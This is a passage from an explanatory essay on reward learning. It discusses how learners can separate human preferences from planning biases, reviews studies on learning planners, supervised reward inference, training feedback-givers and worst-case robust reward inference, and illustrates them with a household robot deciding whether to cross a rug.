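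This part is only a conjecture, and an obvious objection is that the policy is complicated too. If a person's behaviour comes from something like wants and plans in the brain, the reasonable pair could be the shortest way to generate it. The pair that ignores the reward would then be slightly longer, and even a small difference can matter a lot. If each extra bit halves a program's prior probability, ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. The argument for the conjecture would also seem to undermine physics, since one could replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens, but few physicists would give up on simplicity for that reason.

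The reply doesn't deal with the reversed pair. An instruction to pick the lowest total is as short as one to pick the highest, so there is no reason to expect the true pair to be shorter. The difference also matters more here than between two physical theories that make identical predictions, because a robot that chose the wrong pair would work against its owner.

### Assumptions that break the tie

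People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. These assumptions can't be learned from behaviour alone.

Assuming that people are usually better than chance at getting what they want would rule out the perverse planner. *Normative assumptions* discusses another assumption, that people are right when they say they regret something. If the owner sends the robot over the rug and then says that was a mistake, the learner would lower its estimate of how much the owner likes that route. Without the assumption, the learner would treat the remark only as more behaviour to explain. The essay notes that people sometimes lie or mislead, so the assumption will sometimes be false.

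Looking at how a person decides could also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confident manner, that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read her code to see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But they would still have to know that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really meant that, and nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain.

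It is unclear how many such assumptions would be enough. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic case in which a few labelled examples, such as "this is a bias", let a program make sense of everything people have written about their wishes and mistakes. In the pessimistic case, a few labels might not teach a program to tell wishes from biases, because the two can lead to similar behaviour. For example, someone who pays more for chocolate after seeing a high number behaves much like someone who pays more for chocolate they find tastier. In a comment on the essay, Sammy Martin proposes comparing what people do with what they approve of. Some biases, such as impatience, affect actions more than approval, so differences between the two could help to identify them.

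### Learning how people plan

If a learner knew the planner, it could go back to ordinary reward inference. This would remove the ambiguity between R and −R, but it would not always identify the reward function, since a perfect planner often behaves the same way under many reward functions. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) therefore goes too far in claiming that knowing a person's policy and planner is enough to deduce their preferences.

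Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. To get around the impossibility result, they added one of two assumptions: either the learner knows the person's reward function in some of the tasks, or the person is close to optimal.

Their planner was a neural network with layers that imitate the Bellman update. When they knew the rewards in some mazes, they trained the network to predict the person's policy from a maze and its rewards. They then froze the network and adjusted the rewards in new mazes until its predictions matched what the person did. When they knew none of the rewards, they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behavior.

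The people were simulated and came in six types. One was optimal, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident that its moves would succeed, and one was underconfident. The other two discounted hyperbolically, with one giving in to nearby temptations and the other planning around them. Each type also had a noisy version that followed the Boltzmann rule. The researchers scored each learner by the share of the best possible reward that an agent would earn by planning with the inferred rewards. The table averages these scores over the noiseless and noisy types.

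| Learner | Noiseless people | Noisy people |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal people | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann-rational people | 75% | 85% |
| Network that learns the planner from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network that starts from optimal, then learns both | 87% | 86% |
| Network that learns both from scratch | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimal people | 96% | 48% |

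Learning the planner gave the best average results, but Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit was small compared with the loss from replacing an exact planner with an approximate network. The exact planner did better with every noiseless type of person, even when its assumptions were wrong. Their conclusion doesn't extend to noisy people. When the person was rational apart from Boltzmann noise, the exact planner earned only 9%, against 91% for the network with known rewards.

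The learner that started from scratch confirms the impossibility result in practice. Nothing led it to favour a rational planner with R over a perverse one with −R, and the rewards it inferred were almost useless. Yet it predicted behaviour best. When the researchers moved the walls, it correctly predicted 72% of the optimal person's moves, compared with 64% for the network that had started from optimal. The exact planner predicted only 26%, although its inferred rewards were nearly perfect. (Several moves are often equally good, which makes exact predictions hard.) A designer who chose the learner that best predicted people in new mazes would therefore have chosen the one that was worst at inferring rewards.

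### From behaviour straight to reward

*Supervised Reward Inference* also requires tasks with known rewards, but skips the planner. It trains a network to predict the reward of any state from examples of a person's behaviour. The behaviour doesn't have to be an attempt at the task. For example, someone can show a robot what they want by pointing at a cup without picking it up.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the method provably converges to the average reward of all people who would behave in the observed way. Maximising that average gives the highest expected return possible with the same information.

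The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot arm. A score of 0 meant the arm got no closer to the goal than where it started, and 1 meant it reached the goal. In one task the arm had to pick up and place an object, but the demonstrations only showed it reaching towards the goal. An agent trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, and one trained on the true reward scored 0.90. Three methods that imitate the demonstrator scored 0 or less. The method could also learn from an arm that consistently reached for the wrong place, even the mirror image of the goal, because it could use the examples with known rewards to correct the error. For every type of simulated person in the mazes of Shah and colleagues, it did at least as well as their method with known rewards.

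But the method needs a lot of labelled data. In a harder test, where the arm circled a point away from the goal, the pick-and-place score was 0.78 with 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 labelled states in each, but only 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 labelled states in each. When the labelled states didn't cover everywhere an agent might go, the inferred reward sometimes had false peaks that the agent could exploit.

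The guarantee also assumes that new people behave like those in the training data. Suppose 90% of the owners in the training data who steer round a rug do so because they mind it (w = 3), and the other 10% have the controls backwards and don't mind it (w = 0). The learner estimates w at the average, 2.7. If half of the new owners who steer round the rug have the controls backwards, the correct average is 1.5, but the learner still estimates 2.7.

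### Teaching people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues try to make people answer as the learner assumes, rather than fitting the learner's model to people. They aim to change how people turn their preferences into answers without changing the preferences themselves.

In the first experiment, the researchers showed people each segment's partial return or regret beside it. In the second, they taught people to calculate one of these scores and had them practise choosing by it. In a variation, people learned the method in the delivery game and then compared segments from a new game about a spaceship. In the last experiment, the researchers changed only the question. They asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage answers based on partial return, they asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and for regret, "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

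| Intervention | Target | People | Answers moved towards target | Learned reward improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the score | Partial return | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| Display the score | Regret | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 | Yes | No |
| Training | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
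| New question | Partial return | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

The "People" column shows how many people received the intervention. The last column gives the researchers' judgment of how often the learned rewards led to near-optimal driving, which they did not test statistically.

Displaying the score works but has little practical use, because a designer who could calculate it would already know the reward function. Training is more practical, but the regret training did not carry over to the new game, probably because it was tiring. People trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating and following the rule than people trained in partial return. They also had less room to change, since the untrained control group already tended to choose by regret.

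Changing the question is easy, but the effects were small and hard to predict. In the version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to judge by change in expected return, but the answers moved significantly towards regret instead.

Better agreement with the model doesn't guarantee a better learned reward, either. Partial-return training did not improve the learned reward, because the comparisons still did not resolve the constant-shift problem.

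### Are the answers still their own?

People trained to give feedback may answer differently than they would have without training. Most owners would prefer a robot driving towards its dock to one driving away, but the two segments can have equal partial returns, so someone trained to compare segments by partial return should answer "same". If the learner knows which question they are answering, this doesn't misrepresent what they want, just as a customer can rate the food separately from the service.

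Making feedback fit the human model works only if people have a reward function that they can consult in more than one way. In these experiments they did, because the researchers had taught them the value of every coin and sheep. This let the researchers check the answers, but it also means the experiments can't show whether training changes people's own preferences.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people partly construct their preferences, and that a reward function may not represent them adequately. An owner who has never thought about what one square of rug is worth may make up a number during the training, and how the trainer explains the task could affect that number. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues themselves cite evidence that people sometimes override their own judgement when they know their answers will shape a machine. A useful check would be to show people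 what the robot does with the learned reward and ask whether they like it, both before and after the effect of the training has worn off.

The researchers also suggest asking for both kinds of answer, since partial return contains information about outcomes and regret about decisions.

### Preparing for the worst case

Feedback may still leave several reward functions possible. Most methods pick one of them more or less arbitrarily and act as if it were correct. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, keep the whole set, which they call the *feasible set*, and choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss:

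$$x^* = \arg\min_{x}\;\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\;\text{loss}(r, x)$$

Here 𝓡 is the feasible set and x is whatever the designer has to choose, such as a policy.

The owner's choice of the detour 73% of the time shows only that the rug penalty w exceeds the move penalty s by 0.5. Suppose the designers also know that s is between 0 and 1. In the next room, sparing two rug squares takes six extra moves, so the detour is better by 2w − 6s, or 1 − 4s, which could be anything from 1 to −3. A robot that arbitrarily settled on s = 0 would take the detour and might lose 3. The straight route can lose at most 1, so the cautious robot minimizes its worst-case loss by driving over the rug. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* uses a centroid, a kind of average of the candidates, instead of the worst case. If every value of s counts equally, the centroid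 also favours the straight route here.

The designer can also use the worst-case loss to judge whether the feedback is good enough. Lazzati and Metelli call this loss the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for the decision at hand. They tested the idea on a simulated road with three kinds of object, which a simulated person, Alice, valued differently. The task was to estimate how much Alice preferred always steering right to always steering left. The true answer was 0.39, but six pieces of feedback narrowed it only to between −0.62 and 1.02. The method chose the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An arbitrary choice from that range could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. The method also shows that the feedback had not established which way of driving Alice preferred, because the range includes both negative and positive values.

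Their algorithm handles only questions that compare two policies, though the framework covers other kinds. The algorithm provably needs only a moderate amount of data and computation.

The guarantee holds only if the true reward function is in the feasible set, and the human model determines what is in that set. For the heirloom's owner, w is 11, but random answers make it look smaller. If the designers know that s is 1 and assume the plain Boltzmann rule, the feasible set contains only one reward function, with w just under 2.5. The method then calculates a worst-case loss of zero, but the robot drives over the heirloom in the next room, at a real loss of 16.

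A weaker human model would help here. Lazzati and Metelli's framework can also use the assumption that the option the person prefers is at least as good as the other. If the designers apply this to the owner's usual choice, they learn only that w is at least 1. If they also rule out values above 20, the detour in the next room could lose at most 4 and the straight route could lose up to 34, so the robot takes the detour. An owner who hardly minds the rug will sometimes have a long wait. If the designers keep weakening the model until no assumptions about people are left, every reward function is back in the set, and Everitt and colleagues' theorem applies.

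### What each remedy must already know

All of these methods replace one assumption about people with another.

| Remedy | What it must know about people |
|---|---|
| Learn the planner from known rewards | What they want in some tasks, and that they plan the same way in others |
| Learn the planner and rewards together | That they are close to optimal and plan consistently |
| *Supervised Reward Inference* | What they want in many tasks, and that new people behave like the old ones |
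| Influence the answers | That they can follow the model without changing what they want |
| Prepare for the worst case | A human model loose enough not to exclude the truth |

Knowing what people want in some tasks may be the most realistic requirement. Researchers can set tasks with an agreed score, as they did for the van drivers, and observe how people play. But someone may be more or less careful in a game than in their own kitchen, so a planner learned from the game may not describe how they act at home. Assuming that people are close to optimal avoids this problem, but that assumption is least plausible for long or unfamiliar tasks, where help would be most valuable.

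The methods also differ in how easily a designer can notice a false assumption. If the rewards for some tasks are known, the designer can hold out some of those tasks and check whether the learner infers their rewards correctly. This test isn't available to the method that learns the planner and rewards together if nobody knows any of the rewards. Preparing for the worst case allows a partial test, because the feasible set is empty when no candidate can explain the feedback. The robot could also ask its owner before a risky action, but its human model affects whether it is unsure enough to ask.

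### Language models as human models

Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they might supply some of the missing knowledge about people. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025) tested whether these models could predict how people would respond to digital health programmes. In one study, the reward function obtained from Llama-3.3-70B was more accurate than assuming an average response every time or using a reward function based on people's guesses, but less accurate than one estimated from part of the real data. The best language models were generally about as good as the people who guessed, though in two of the studies those people were better than every model at predicting how users' situations would change.

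These rewards were quantities that researchers could measure, so the study doesn't show that a language model can separate what people want from how they plan. Two papers from 2026 also give reasons not to treat a chatbot as a typical person. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that language models and people choose their own goals differently. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that models become less like people during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, often with the help of human ratings. A developer looking for a model of human behaviour should therefore also test the version from before post-training.

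But a human model could recognise people's mistakes without behaving like a person, and an assistant that reasons well might be better at this than an imitation of a typical person. Language models can explain why anchoring is a bias and a taste for chocolate isn't, which is some support for Armstrong's optimistic case. A shopping assistant would also have to estimate how much of a particular customer's offer came from an irrelevant number and how much from liking the chocolate. Developers could test this by showing the number to only some customers and checking whether the model predicts the difference in offers. They would still be assuming that an offer made without the number is closer to what the customer wants.
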